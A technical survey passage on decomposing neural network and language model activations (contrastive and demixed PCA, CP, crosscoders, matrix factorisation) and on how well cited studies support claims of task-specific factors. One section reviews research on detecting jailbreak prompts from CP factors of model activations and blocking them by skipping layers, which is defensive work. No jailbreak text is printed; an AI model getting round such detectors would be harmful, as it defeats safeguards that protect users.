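Comparing means can't find a factor that averages to zero within a task. Suppose half of the translation prompts ask for French and half for German, and the network represents the target language as +1 or −1 along one direction. These values cancel in the mean, so d doesn't reflect the target language.

Contrastive PCA looks for variance instead. Abid, Zhang and colleagues introduced it in *Contrastive Principal Component Analysis* (2017) and published it the following year in *Exploring patterns enriched in a dataset with contrastive principal component analysis* (2018). The method takes a target dataset with covariance matrix C₁ and a background dataset with covariance matrix C₂, and finds the unit vector v that maximises

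vᵀ(C₁ − αC₂)v.

The solution is the leading eigenvector of C₁ − αC₂. The parameter α sets the penalty for background variance. At α = 0, the method is ordinary PCA of the target, and as α grows, it considers only directions in which the background hardly varies. For example, with translation as the target and copying as the background, three directions might have these variances and scores:

| Direction | Translation | Copying | Score at α = 0 | Score at α = 2 | Score at α = 10 |
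|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic | 10 | 9 | 10 | −8 | −80 |
| Target language | 3 | 0.5 | 3 | 2 | −2 |
| Minor | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.4 |

Contrastive PCA finds the target language only when α is between about 0.8 and 6.4. Below that range it picks the topic direction, and above it the minor direction. Because it centres each dataset separately, it can't detect a fixed vector that translation adds to every activation. The difference of means can detect that vector but misses factors that change the variance and not the mean, so it makes sense to use both methods.

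In one test, Abid and colleagues placed handwritten zeros and ones on photographs of grass. The first two principal components of 5,000 of these images mostly described the grass. The digits formed two clusters when other grass photographs were used as background data, with α = 2. Photographs of bikes or sky worked about as well, so the background data need not match exactly.

To choose α, their algorithm tries 40 values, groups the resulting subspaces by the angles between them and shows the user one result from each group. De Oliveira, Garg and colleagues (2025) object in *Identifying patterns differing between high-dimensional datasets with generalized contrastive PCA* that the user cannot know which result is correct. They compared happy and angry faces with neutral faces of the same people. At α = 0.2, the faces clustered clearly by skin colour, and at α = 1.7, they separated by expression,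 though less cleanly. A user without labels would probably have chosen α = 0.2, the wrong result, because its clusters were clearer.

Their alternative divides the difference in variance by the total:

vᵀ(C₁ − C₂)v / vᵀ(C₁ + C₂)v.

In the table above, this ratio is 0.05 for the topic, 0.71 for the target language and 0.33 for the minor direction, so it selects the target language without any α. Ratios of this kind lead to a generalised eigenvalue problem, and *The Rayleigh Quotient and Contrastive Principal Component Analysis II* (Jackson, Carilli and Pachter, 2026) develops this connection for a family of contrastive methods. The ratio is unstable where both variances are close to zero, which is common when there are fewer prompts than hidden units. De Oliveira and colleagues exclude directions with no variance before computing it.

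Whether a factor is specific to a task depends on the background it is compared with. Activations that vary along a direction in translation but not in copying may vary just as much along it in summarising. *Capturing patterns of variation unique to a specific dataset* (2021) uses several backgrounds. For example, it looks for the features of a frightened face by using pictures of six other emotions as backgrounds. Several tasks could serve as backgrounds in the same way.

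### Demixed PCA

Kobak, Brendel and colleagues (2016), in *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data*, developed a method for experiments with several labelled variables. Let X hold the centred activations, with hidden units as rows and prompts as columns. Demixed PCA first splits X by averaging, as in an analysis of variance:

X = X(task) + X(topic) + X(interaction) + X(noise).

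For the hidden unit in the two-by-two design, the overall mean is 4. Its entries in X(task) are +2 for translation and −2 for copying, its entries in X(topic) are −1 for sport and +1 for cooking, and the interaction is zero. For each part, the method then finds a decoder D, which reads a few components from the full activations, and an encoder F, which turns them back into activation patterns. For the task, they minimise

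‖X(task) − FDX‖².

The solution takes three steps:

1. Regress X(task) on X, which gives A = X(task)Xᵀ(XXᵀ)⁻¹.
2. Apply PCA to AX and keep the leading directions as the columns of F.
3. Set D = FᵀA.

The loss penalises a decoder that responds to topic or noise, because X(task) contains neither. With only two tasks, X(task) has rank one, so there is just one task component.

The decoder and the encoder usually point in different directions. In the toy network used earlier, copying writes along (1, 0) and translation writes along (1, 1), which is translation's encoder. Its decoder has to be perpendicular to (1, 0) to read the strength of translation without interference from copying, so it is (0, 1), 45 degrees from the encoder. Monitoring translation requires the decoder and adding or removing it requires the encoder, but the difference of means gives only one vector for both.

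Kobak and colleagues applied demixed PCA to 832 neurons from monkeys that had to compare two vibrations. They measured the share of each component's variance that came from a single source, such as the stimulus or the decision. This share averaged 0.98 over the first 15 demixed components, compared with 0.76 for ordinary principal components and 0.55 for single neurons. Together, the demixed components explained almost as much variance as the principal components. In all four of their datasets, between 65% and 90% of the signal variance didn't depend on the condition. If activations in language models are similar, most of the leading principal components will capture patterns that all tasks share.

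Demixed PCA needs discrete variables and data for every combination of their values, called a cell. Unequal numbers of prompts per cell can distort correlations. In a simulation, two neurons had a correlation of zero with 10 points in each of four cells, but 0.8 when two of the cells had 100 points. Working with cell averages corrects this, but reweighting can't replace the data missing from an empty cell. The method also fails if the main directions of task and topic overlap completely, since no linear decoder can then separate them. When there are fewer prompts than hidden units, XXᵀ has no inverse, so the regression needs a penalty on large weights. Kobak and colleagues choose the penalty's strength by cross-validation.

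Task identity can be one of the variables. *The prefrontal cortex encodes task-identity information and flexibly adjusts its sensory processes* uses demixed PCA to divide neural variance across three tasks into parts for the task, the target's location and their interaction. *Charting trajectories of human thought using large language models* (2025) applies demixed PCA to a language model's embeddings of two kinds of spoken narrative, and separates changes over time from differences between the two kinds.

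### Reading specificity from an unsupervised factor

A CP decomposition doesn't use task labels, so the researcher compares the loadings with the labels afterwards. One simple index for factor r and task T is the share of its squared loadings that falls on prompts of that task:

s(r, T) = Σ a_r(i)² over prompts in T / Σ a_r(i)² over all prompts.

If a study uses equal numbers of prompts from ten tasks, a factor equally active on all ten has an index of 0.1, and a factor active on only one has an index of 1. The index tests only the first of the four claims.

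The advantage of finding factors without labels is that the labels can't have created the pattern. Methods that use labels always return a direction, even when the labels are meaningless. With 1,000 prompts and 4,096 hidden units, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even groups chosen at random, so only its accuracy on new prompts is evidence that the labels match a real pattern in the activations.

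An unsupervised fit finds the patterns that explain the most variance, and these may mix the task with something else. *Invariant Features in Language Models* (2026) compared PCA with a decomposition that uses labels to separate changes of meaning from changes of wording. The share of nuisance variation that leaked into the result was typically around 0.001 with labels and 0.3 to 0.7 with PCA. The comparison favours the labelled method because it is designed to make this separation, but the difference is very large.

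Removing a known source of variation can help even without task labels. *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) studied a transformer that infers its task from context. It recovered the task vectors by applying PCA separately to the activations of each current token and then clustering them. A CP fit might also benefit from separating the activations by current token.

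Picking the most specific of many factors introduces another bias, because chance inflates the winner's apparent specificity. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) fits 150 principal components and selects the one that best separates two languages by Cohen's d (the difference in means divided by the standard deviation). If none of the 150 truly separated the groups, the best would still reach a d of about 0.03 with the paper's 20,000 sentence pairs, and about 0.6 with only 50 prompts per task, which looks like a moderate effect. Choosing the factor on half of the prompts and measuring its specificity on the other half removes this bias.

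None of this protects against confounded prompts, which mislead methods with and without labels alike.

### Language subspaces

Punglia and colleagues tested how well an estimated subspace accounts for the language of a prompt. They recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt in four open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters. They estimated the subspaces using 7,500 competition problems from the MATH dataset in eleven languages, then tested them on held-out problems and on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school problems in the same languages. The mathematics stays the same across languages, which removes the most obvious confound, but translation also changes the wording and the number of tokens.

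Their first measure, capture, is ‖Uᵀv‖²/‖v‖² averaged over problems and all 55 pairs of languages, where v is the difference between the activations for one problem in two languages and the columns of U are an orthonormal basis of the subspace. Capture was lowest in the middle layers. At these low points on MGSM, more than half of the squared difference was outside each subspace. Ten MEAN-SVD directions captured between 24% and 45% of it, depending on the model, and ten DIFFPCA directions captured between 30% and 46%.

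Ordinary PCA without language labels did nearly as well. It captured more than MEAN-SVD in two of the four models, but less than DIFFPCA in all four. The language directions therefore overlap heavily with the directions in which activations vary most for any reason.

Capture rose slowly with the number of directions. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5-7B, on held-out MATH problems, DIFFPCA captured 48% with 10 directions, 57% with 20 and 74% with 100. A random subspace of 100 directions captured 3%.

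The second test removed the subspace and measured how well a linear classifier could still identify the language. In three of the models, removing ten MEAN-SVD directions reduced the accuracy of a classifier trained on the original activations from 100% to between 24% and 36%, where chance is about 9%. In the fourth model, R1-Distill-7B, accuracy stayed at 95%. Removing ten directions from unlabelled PCA reduced accuracy by a similar amount in the same three models, and removing ten random directions did not reduce it.

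A classifier retrained on the edited activations was at least 99.7% accurate in every condition, even with 100 directions removed. The first classifier had failed because it relied on the removed directions, but plenty of information about language remained elsewhere in the activations. Researchers who tested only the first classifier might have concluded that they had found where the model stores language.

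In the third test, Punglia and colleagues edited Qwen2.5-7B while it processed the prompt. The edits weakened the language component in layers 10 to 19 and strengthened it in layers 20 to 27. They tried 37 configurations and scored whether each answer was correct, whether it was in the language of the problem, and whether it was both.

| Intervention | Correct | Right language | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
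| None | 62.8% | 99.8% | 62.6% |
| Rank 10, half dose | 65.8% | 80.6% | 53.8% |
| Rank 1, full dose | 64.5% | 99.3% | 64.2% |

Of the 37 configurations, the rank-10 edit had the highest accuracy, but about a fifth of its answers were not in the right language. Twelve configurations improved accuracy, and only three improved the joint score. The best of these, the rank-one edit, gained 1.6 points, but it was selected and evaluated on the same problems, so the gain needs to be confirmed on new ones.

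Changing the prompt had a similar effect without editing the activations. When the worked examples and the answer cue were in Chinese and the problem stayed in its own language, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose by 3.4 points and the share of answers in the right language fell by 95 points. The better score after an edit may therefore come only from the model switching to a language in which it is better at mathematics.

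Of the four claims, the study establishes separability. The subspaces correspond to language, and an observer can decode language from the activations, but the same information is also available outside the subspaces. The loss of the right output language is some evidence for the third claim, but none of the 37 configurations edited a random or unlabelled subspace, so other edits of the same size might have had the same effect. All the generation tests used mathematics problems, so the fourth claim remains untested.

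### Concept and token subspaces

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, derived their subspaces from the weights of Llama-2-7b instead of its activations. Earlier work had identified two kinds of attention head, the units that make up an attention block. Concept induction heads copy the meaning of a word, and token induction heads copy its exact tokens. A head reads an activation with a value matrix V and writes the result back with an output matrix O, so the product OV shows which information it passes on. Feucht and colleagues added these products over the 80 strongest heads of one kind:

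L = Σ OV.

Multiplying an activation by L gives a view of it through those heads, called a concept lens or a token lens. Each lens was tested with word analogies. If L extracts meaning, then L(Athens) − L(Greece) + L(China) should be closer to L(Beijing) than to L of any other word in the task. Accuracy was up to 80% with the concept lens, compared with 47% for the raw activations.

The concept lens did better on analogies based on semantic relations, such as capital cities and family members, while the token lens did better on those based on changes of spelling, such as "code" to "coding". Both worked for plural nouns, but only the token lens worked for plural verbs. As a control, Feucht and colleagues used the sum over all attention heads, which did worse than the better lens on every task except adverbs, comparatives and superlatives.

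Each lens is a sum of 80 heads and has full rank, so strictly speaking it does not select a subspace. Accuracy held with only the 256 largest singular components of each lens, so a sixteenth of the 4,096 dimensions is enough for these analogies. That is still far more than one direction per task, and each lens is used for many analogies.

This is stronger evidence of selectivity than a single successful classifier would be, since each lens beats the other on some tasks, and the lenses come from components that the model uses to read its activations. But the researchers did the vector arithmetic outside the model. They didn't remove either subspace and measure whether Llama-2-7b got worse at naming capitals but not at spelling. The result therefore shows that meaning and spelling are separable in the activations, but it doesn't show whether either kind of task depends only on its own subspace.

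## What decompositions of trained networks have found

Punglia et al. and Feucht et al. knew in advance which distinction they were looking for. Most of the studies below decompose first and then work out what the components correspond to. Two fit a CP model to the activations of language models, and neither compares it with a simpler method. The others factor something else, such as the weights of a dictionary or the activations of one layer, or study a small network whose factors the researchers built in.

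### From brain recordings to small networks

Tensor decomposition of neural activity has a longer history in neuroscience. In 2018, Williams and colleagues applied tensor component analysis, the neuroscientists' name for CP, to an artificial network as well as to animal recordings. According to *WormTensor*, a paper on whole-brain activity in a roundworm, the method can extract gradual changes in neural activity as mice learn. These changes appear in the trial loadings, and averaging over trials would remove them.

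*Dynamic organization of cerebellar climbing fiber response and synchrony* applies the method to neurons in the cerebellum, with time, neuron and the combination of cue and response as the modes. Four components accounted for about half of the variance among 6,445 response profiles. One was strong on hits but weak on false alarms, and peaked 200 milliseconds after the cue. Another had the opposite pattern and peaked at 100 milliseconds. Recordings alone can't show whether the animals needed either component.

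Neuroscientists have also compared how simple the structure of neural recordings is along each mode. *Tensor Analysis Reveals Distinct Population Structure that Parallels the Different Computational Roles* (2016) found that recordings from the primary visual cortex were simplest along the neuron mode, and those from the primary motor cortex along the condition mode. In idealised linear models, structure is simplest along the neuron mode when neurons respond to external variables, and along the condition mode when the population follows its own dynamics. A Tucker decomposition would allow the same comparison for a language model.

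Watanabe, Hiramatsu and Kashino (2018), in *Knowledge Discovery from Layered Neural Networks based on Non-negative Task Decomposition*, factored a trained network without using its activations as the data matrix. They described each hidden unit by its effects instead. To measure the effect of an input on a unit, they replaced that input with its average over the training data and took the root-mean-square change in the unit's output. To measure the effect of the unit on a network output, they replaced the unit's own value with its average. After rescaling both kinds of effect to lie between 0 and 1, they joined them into one row per unit and factored the resulting matrix:

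V ≈ TU, with no negative entries in T or U.

Each row of U is called a task, a pattern of inputs used and outputs affected. Each row of T gives one unit's share in every task. Units from different layers can take part in the same task, because the rows of U describe inputs and outputs, not positions in a layer.

For their first test, they generated data from three separate networks, each with two hidden layers of 15 units, and trained a single network on all of it. The factorisation recovered the division, with each task mainly linking one original network's inputs to that network's outputs. On real data, the division was less clear. In a network that predicted the prices of taro, radish and carrot from the previous 36 months, one task predicted taro and radish, mostly from the price of taro one month and one year earlier. In a network that sorted 20 × 20 pixel drawings into ten classes,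 a single task was used for rectangles, hearts and diamonds.

Half of each row comes from an ablation, so a task in this sense includes evidence that certain outputs depend on its units. But the ablation replaces one unit at a time, so if two units carry the same information and either is enough, both look unimportant. Watanabe and colleagues also set the number of tasks by hand and did not compare the method with any alternative. Only the synthetic data had a known answer to check against.

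### CP factors of adversarial and ordinary prompts

Kadali and Papalexakis (2025), in *Do Internal Layers of LLMs Reveal Patterns for Jailbreak Detection?*, applied CP directly to language model activations to distinguish ordinary prompts from adversarial ones, which try to get a model to produce content it would normally refuse. They used 240 prompts for GPT-J, a transformer with six billion parameters and 28 layers, and 400 for Mamba-2, a 64-layer model that replaces attention with a recurrent component called a mixer.

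For each of six layers per model, they stacked the activations into a tensor with token position, hidden unit and prompt as its modes, and fitted a CP decomposition. This gave each prompt one loading per factor, and these loadings were the only input to four standard classifiers trained to predict the type of prompt. Each classifier was tested on the fifth of the prompts left out of its training. The scores below are F1 scores (normally the harmonic mean of precision and recall), in per cent.

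| Activations | Layer | Random forest | Linear support vector machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, attention output | 4 | 84.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-J, attention output | 26 | 94.5 | 77.1 |
| GPT-J, layer output | 4 | 67.5 | 52.9 |
| GPT-J, layer output | 27 | 90.4 | 93.3 |
| Mamba-2, mixer output | 6 | 78.5 | 76.5 |
| Mamba-2, mixer output | 32 | 93.5 | 92.7 |
| Mamba-2, mixer output | 63 | 81.5 | 79.5 |

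The best scores are high, so the loadings carry information about the type of prompt. Kadali and Papalexakis conclude that attention and mixer outputs are more informative than layer outputs. This holds for most layers they tested, but in layer 27 of GPT-J the layer output scored higher with all four classifiers.

All 48 scores for Mamba-2 are multiples of a quarter of a per cent, allowing for truncation to one decimal. Accuracies on 400 prompts would fit this pattern and ordinary F1 scores generally wouldn't, so the scores are probably accuracies. The paper doesn't give the proportion of adversarial prompts, so it is hard to say what a classifier with no information would score. The linear classifier on GPT-J's attention outputs scored 77.1% at all six layers, which corresponds to 185 of 240 prompts. It may have been relying on something that hardly changes with depth, such as prompt length.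 Fitting prompts of different lengths into one tensor requires padding or cutting them, and padding makes length visible in the prompt loadings. A classifier that used only length would have been a useful baseline.

More important, there is no comparison with a linear classifier trained on the activations or on the same number of principal components. Without one, the results don't show that the tensor decomposition helped. They also don't test whether CP determined individual factors. A linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the loadings, so if the factors were mixed by any invertible matrix, different weights would give the same sum. Apart from the effects of any penalty on large weights, its accuracy depends only on the subspace that the loadings span. A random forest does depend on individual loadings, because it compares them with thresholds one at a time. Its advantage on GPT-J's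 attention outputs may therefore reflect the individual factors, but it could also arise if the factors differed greatly in size, which affects the other classifiers more.

The choice of token position as a mode is questionable too, because these prompts did not share a template.

Their later paper, *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (Kadali and Papalexakis, 2026), extends the analysis to every layer of eight models, including base and instruction-tuned versions of GPT-J, LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Each decomposition has 20 factors. The two types of prompt were already easy to separate in early layers, which Kadali and Papalexakis interpret as a sign that the models encode adversarial intent soon after the input. But early activations also stay close to the words of the prompt, so a difference in vocabulary would produce the same result. Again, they did not use PCA or train a linear classifier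 on raw activations.

The new experiment intervenes on a version of LLaMA-3.1-8B from which others had removed the safety training. At each layer, the method projects the activation x onto the 20 hidden-unit vectors of the CP fit,

z = Wᵀx,

and a logistic regression on z estimates the probability that the prompt is adversarial. If the probability exceeds 0.7, the model skips that layer. Kadali and Papalexakis tried this on 100 adversarial and 100 ordinary prompts that they had not used for fitting.

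| What the model skips | Adversarial prompts blocked | Ordinary prompts answered normally |
|---|---|---|
| Layer output | 78 of 100 | 94 of 100 |
| Attention output only | 61 of 100 | 92 of 100 |

An answer counted as blocked if it was harmless, truncated, repetitive or incoherent. Skipping enough layers will break any model, so the 78 blocked prompts may partly reflect general damage. The 94 ordinary answers stayed intact at least partly because the classifiers selected fewer layers to skip. A detector that stopped the model whenever it recognised an adversarial prompt could do as well by these criteria. The experiment lacks a control that skips the same number of randomly chosen layers on the same prompts, which would show whether the choice of layers mattered.

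The intervention removes everything a layer contributes, rather than a single factor. The CP decomposition only supplies a 20-dimensional subspace for the classifier, and PCA would also supply one. Of the four claims one might make about a translation factor, these two papers support only the claim that an observer can decode the class of a prompt, and they support it for all 20 factors together. Neither paper identifies a single factor that is active on adversarial prompts and tests the effect of removing it.

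### Latents that depend on several layers

A tensor model can also organise the weights of an interpretability tool. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, did this for crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that take in several layers at once. A crosscoder has one list of latents for all the layers. Each latent has an encoder vector and a decoder vector at every layer, so that, before it applies the sparsity rule, the crosscoder computes the latents by adding up contributions from all the layers:

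z = ReLU(E₁ᵀx₁ + E₂ᵀx₂ + … + E_Lᵀx_L + b).

It then reconstructs the activation at layer ℓ as Dℓz plus a constant vector. In principle, one latent could represent a concept that persists across layers, which separate autoencoders for each layer would each have to learn.

To find out whether latents really use several layers, Demou and colleagues computed a coherence score. If s₁ to s_L measure how much a latent depends on each layer, its coherence is

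(s₁ + s₂ + … + s_L) / (largest s).

With eight layers, the score ranges from 1, when the latent depends on only one layer, to 8, when it depends equally on all of them. Norm coherence measures this dependence by the length of the latent's decoder vector at each layer. Functional coherence measures it by the relative change in the latent's value when the crosscoder receives zeros in place of that layer's activation.

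On Pythia-410M, a small open model, standard crosscoders had an average norm coherence above 7 but a functional coherence of about 2. Their latents write to nearly all eight layers but take their values from about two, so anyone who looked only at the weights would have wrongly concluded that the latents spanned the network.

Demou and colleagues stacked the crosscoder's encoder matrices into a tensor with hidden units, latents and layers as its modes, and did the same with the decoder matrices. They replaced both tensors with low-rank factorisations, so that all latents draw on shared patterns across layers. Their main version uses a tensor ring, in which each weight is the trace of a product of three small matrices, one each for the hidden unit, the latent and the layer. They also added layer masking, which sets each layer's input to zero with a probability of 5% during training but still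 requires the crosscoder to reconstruct that layer.

They trained crosscoders with 16,384 latents on eight middle layers of four models, giving the factorised versions as many parameters as the standard ones. In a probing test on six classification tasks, they picked the single latent that best separated two classes of text, measured its F1 on new examples, and averaged the scores across tasks.

| Model | One autoencoder per layer | Standard crosscoder | Factorised | Factorised and masked |
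|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Small | 65.7 | 67.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Pythia-410M | 65.0 | 47.4 | 74.3 | 68.1 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 64.6 | 47.0 | 78.4 | 71.2 |
| Gemma2-2B | 64.8 | 51.2 | 81.9 | 73.0 |

Factorisation alone accounts for the probing gains of 11 to 31 points over the standard crosscoder. It also reduced the squared reconstruction error by about 30% to 50%, although on Gemma2-2B the error was still higher than that of the per-layer autoencoders (2.03 compared with 1.58). Masking lowered F1 by 5 to 9 points and made reconstruction very slightly worse.

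Functional coherence, by contrast, stayed at about 2 on Pythia-410M with either factorisation or masking alone, and doubled only when the two were combined. Demou and colleagues suggest that masking pushes a latent to use more layers, but that a standard crosscoder doesn't link the latent's vectors across layers, so it cannot easily extend to new ones. Raising the masking probability to 10% brought coherence to about 4, but F1 fell by up to 14 points. No setting gave both the highest probing scores and the highest coherence.

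Part of the gain in coherence follows from the training, because masking trains the crosscoder to work when a layer is missing and functional coherence measures how well it does so. The score also describes the crosscoder rather than the language model. Because each layer's vector contains the previous layer's, a crosscoder could read a pattern present at all eight layers from just one, and the latent would have a coherence of 1.

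Latents with high coherence look more meaningful. In Gemma2-2B, a latent that responded to American states and cities had a coherence of 6.9, while one that responded to digits scored 1.0, even though its norm coherence was 5.8. Demou and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each latent represented a semantic concept. The number judged to do so rose from 405 to 3,319 in Gemma2-2B and from 399 to 1,195 in Pythia-1.4B. Factorisation and masking both changed in this comparison, so it can't show which caused the increase. They also note that GPT-4o-mini doesn't always make this distinction reliably. They trained each version only once, so the results don't show how much the scores vary by chance.

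None of these results depends on the uniqueness of tensor decompositions. The paper also tests a CP version, which on Pythia-410M has 7,707 components for a tensor of 1,024 hidden units, 16,384 latents and eight layers. The k-ranks sum to at most 8,739, far below the 15,416 that Kruskal's condition for uniqueness requires. With the smallest number of components tested, 963, vectors in general position would just satisfy the condition, but the reconstruction error was about 40% higher. Nobody interprets the components in either case, because the latents are the units of interest and the factorisation only constrains them. *fmxcoders* is good evidence that layers share structure a low-rank model can use, but it doesn't test whether CP recovers the factors of a network.

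### A network with known factors

For most networks, nobody knows the true factors, so nobody can check a decomposition against them. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, avoided this problem by generating the training data from five independent random processes. Each process emits one symbol per step. Three of the processes have three possible symbols and the other two have four, which gives 3³ × 4² = 432 combinations, each with its own token. The transformer receives only sequences of these tokens, with nothing to indicate that each token stands for five symbols.

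To predict the next token well, a network has to keep track of the hidden state of each process. The information it needs about one process is a vector of three numbers with one constraint, so it varies in two dimensions. There are two natural ways to represent all five processes. The joint representation has an entry for each of the 3⁵ = 243 combinations of states and varies in 242 dimensions. The factored representation keeps the five vectors in separate subspaces, which takes 5 × 2 = 10 dimensions.

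The 243 entries form a five-mode tensor. When the processes are independent, this tensor has rank one because it is the outer product of the five vectors. A network can then store either the whole tensor or only the five vectors.

Shai and colleagues found that the transformer stored the factored representation. After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variance in the residual stream. The factored representation would need 10 dimensions and the joint one 135. The network in their main figures had 120 hidden units, too few for the joint representation to fit, so the similar results from a network with 480 hidden units are stronger evidence.

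To locate the subspace of each process, they then held the other four processes fixed, let that one vary, subtracted the mean activation and applied PCA, repeating this for many settings of the fixed four. The five subspaces needed 14 dimensions in total when counted separately and 12 when combined, so they overlapped only slightly. In the untrained network, the subspaces overlapped heavily. In the trained network, the separation was already present in the token embeddings, before any attention or MLP block.

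The factored representation also appeared in an experiment where it was not the best one. Each token had some probability of being replaced by a random one, which makes the best estimates of the five states depend on each other, so the factored representation loses information that would improve prediction. At every noise level, the activations collapsed to about ten dimensions within a few hundred training steps. They stayed close to ten with 20% noise, but later spread into more dimensions when the noise was higher. Shai and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards factoring. It could also mean that the network learns the most useful information first, which in these data is the state of each separate process.

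This is the clearest case of a trained network whose activations divide into parts that match known causes, and it supports looking for low-dimensional factors. It gives less support to the methods for finding them. PCA on all the activations would find the right 11 dimensions, but its components could easily mix the five processes. Shai and colleagues separated the processes only by controlling them directly, and they say that finding such subspaces without supervision will take new tools. Each process also occupies a plane, while a CP factor has only one direction over the hidden units, so a CP model with five factors couldn't represent the five processes. A model with ten factors wouldn't show which pairs belong together.

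These data are also very different from language. The five processes are independent by design and always active, whereas a language model might translate in one prompt and copy in the next. Removing one plane and checking that only the predictions for its process get worse would bring the experiment closer to a test of task-specific factors.

### Matrix factorisation of MLP activations

A matrix has no third mode to separate its factors, so a matrix method needs constraints to do so. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, allow no negative loadings. They collected the activations inside one MLP for many tokens, with hidden units as rows and tokens as columns, and approximated them as

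A ≈ ZY, with Y ≥ 0.

Each column of Z is a feature, a pattern over the units of the MLP, and Y contains its loading on each token. A feature can contain negative values, but its loadings cannot be negative, so features can only be added together. The algorithm sets all but the largest entries of each feature to zero.

The sparsity step does more to determine the features than the non-negative loadings do. With two features z₁ and z₂ and their loadings y₁ and y₂,

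z₁y₁ + z₂y₂ = z₁(y₁ + y₂) + (z₂ − z₁)y₂.

The loadings on the right are non-negative too, so z₂ and z₂ − z₁ are equally valid features. However, z₂ − z₁ is likely to use more units, so the sparsity step would tend to favour z₂. The result can also depend on the random starting values, and Shafran and colleagues say they did not compare different ones.

One study fitted between 100 and 400 features to layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small. To test the features, it used GPT-4o-mini to describe each one from the text that activated it most, then write five sentences that matched the description and five that did not. More than three quarters of the features responded more strongly to the matching sentences. The features did about as well as publicly available sparse autoencoders, and better than autoencoders trained on the same data with the same number of latents, although autoencoders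 of this size were hard to train.

The second test added a feature to the activations while the model continued the words "I think that", and GPT-4o-mini rated whether the text was fluent and matched the concept. The features beat both kinds of autoencoder at every layer tested and often matched or exceeded the difference of means, which uses labels. Each feature's score is the best across several strengths and both signs, which inflates the scores somewhat but gives every method the same advantage.

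A smaller experiment by Shafran and colleagues comes closer to showing specificity. They identified one feature for each day of the week and separated the units shared by all seven features from those used by only one. In GPT-2 Large, amplifying the shared units raised the logits (the scores from which the model computes its probabilities) of all seven days by between 4.7 and 6.0. Amplifying the units specific to one day raised that day's logit by between 0.5 and 4.5 and usually lowered the others, although the units for Thursday also raised Wednesday's by 0.6 and those for Saturday raised Sunday's by 0.7.

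This is better evidence of selectivity than any of the CP studies provide, because the intervention targets particular components and the experiment measures its effect on the alternatives. It shows that amplifying the units can promote a day. Testing whether the model needs them to name the right day would require removing them. The days also differ only in the output word, while tasks such as translating and copying differ in what the model has to do.

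### Regions instead of directions

Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026), in *From Directions to Regions*, avoid the rotation problem by not interpreting individual directions at all. Their model, a mixture of factor analysers, divides the activations of one layer into regions and gives each region its own subspace. An activation in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + noise,

where μₖ is the centre of the region, the columns of Wₖ span its subspace, and z holds the coordinates within it. The data don't determine the axes of a subspace, so Shafran and colleagues interpret it as a whole.

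They trained 12 such models on the residual streams of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, using 100 million activations for each. The models had about 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each with a ten-dimensional subspace. Some regions covered a theme, such as film genres, and position within the region separated fantasy from detective stories. Others covered a single word, such as "National", and position separated sports leagues from government bodies. Broad concepts such as emotions were spread over several neighbouring regions, so a method that looks for one direction per concept would describe them poorly.

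The regions were tested on a published benchmark that measures how well a method isolates one variable in a model's computation, so that changing the variable changes the answer. Three of the four variables are attributes of a place (continent, country and language), and the fourth is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Distributed alignment search, which learns a subspace from labelled examples, is the strongest supervised method in the comparison.

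| Model and variable | PCA | Sparse autoencoder | Mixture of factor analysers | Distributed alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2, continent | 70.0 | 71.7 | 85.7 | 84.2 |
| Gemma-2, language | 56.0 | 58.9 | 64.0 | 69.7 |
| Gemma-2, country | 53.0 | 56.1 | 60.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2, answer position | 77.9 | 64.9 | 80.2 | 92.0 |
| Llama-3.1, continent | 74.0 | 70.6 | 81.6 | 81.1 |
| Llama-3.1, language | 57.0 | 56.8 | 67.3 | 69.1 |
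| Llama-3.1, country | 54.0 | 57.6 | 62.8 | 64.1 |
| Llama-3.1, answer position | 74.3 | 65.6 | 70.5 | 91.7 |

The mixture did better than the sparse autoencoders in all eight cases and better than PCA in seven. The result isn't fully unsupervised, because a mask learned from labelled examples selected which centres and directions to use, as it did for the autoencoders' features. Shafran and colleagues also fitted the mixture to the benchmark's training data, which may have helped it. PCA did better than the autoencoders in four of the eight cases, so it is a serious baseline, and the CP studies are weaker for omitting it.

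When the test was repeated on Gemma-2 with only the centres of the regions, the scores for continent, language and country hardly changed, but the score for answer position fell from 80 to 39. The place attributes therefore depend mostly on which region an activation is in, while answer position depends on where the activation lies within its region. PCA and CP do not make this distinction because they use a single set of factors for the whole activation space.

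The mixture also did well at steering. Moving an activation towards the centre of a region scored roughly twice the median of the sparse autoencoders on Gemma-2-2B and about a third above it on Llama-3.1-8B, where one of the two layers was an exception. The mixture's lead was even wider on interpretability. On average, the parts judged interpretable made up 96% of a reconstruction from the mixture, measured by their length, and 29% of one from an autoencoder. But the criteria differed, since people judged positions within a region by whether nearby activations shared a concept that distant ones lacked, while a language model judged autoencoder latents by whether their existing descriptions fitted the text. The mixture also divides an activation into only two parts, a centre and an offset, so a few favourable judgements are enough for a high score.

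## Components that arise without real structure

Sums of random updates produce factors whose layer loadings can look meaningful, because they rise steadily with depth or peak halfway through the network and then fall. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein, 2018) analyses PCA on a random walk, a path in which each point is the previous point plus a random step. The first component explains 61% of the variance and the second 15%, even though the steps are independent.

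### Why a random walk has smooth components

Suppose a walk has n points in a space with far more than n dimensions, and every step has a length of about one. The derivation has four steps:

1. Write the points as the rows of a matrix X. The shape of the path along each component depends only on XXᵀ, the inner products between pairs of points.
2. Independent steps in a high-dimensional space are almost perpendicular. Points s and t have their first min(s, t) steps in common, so their inner product is close to min(s, t).
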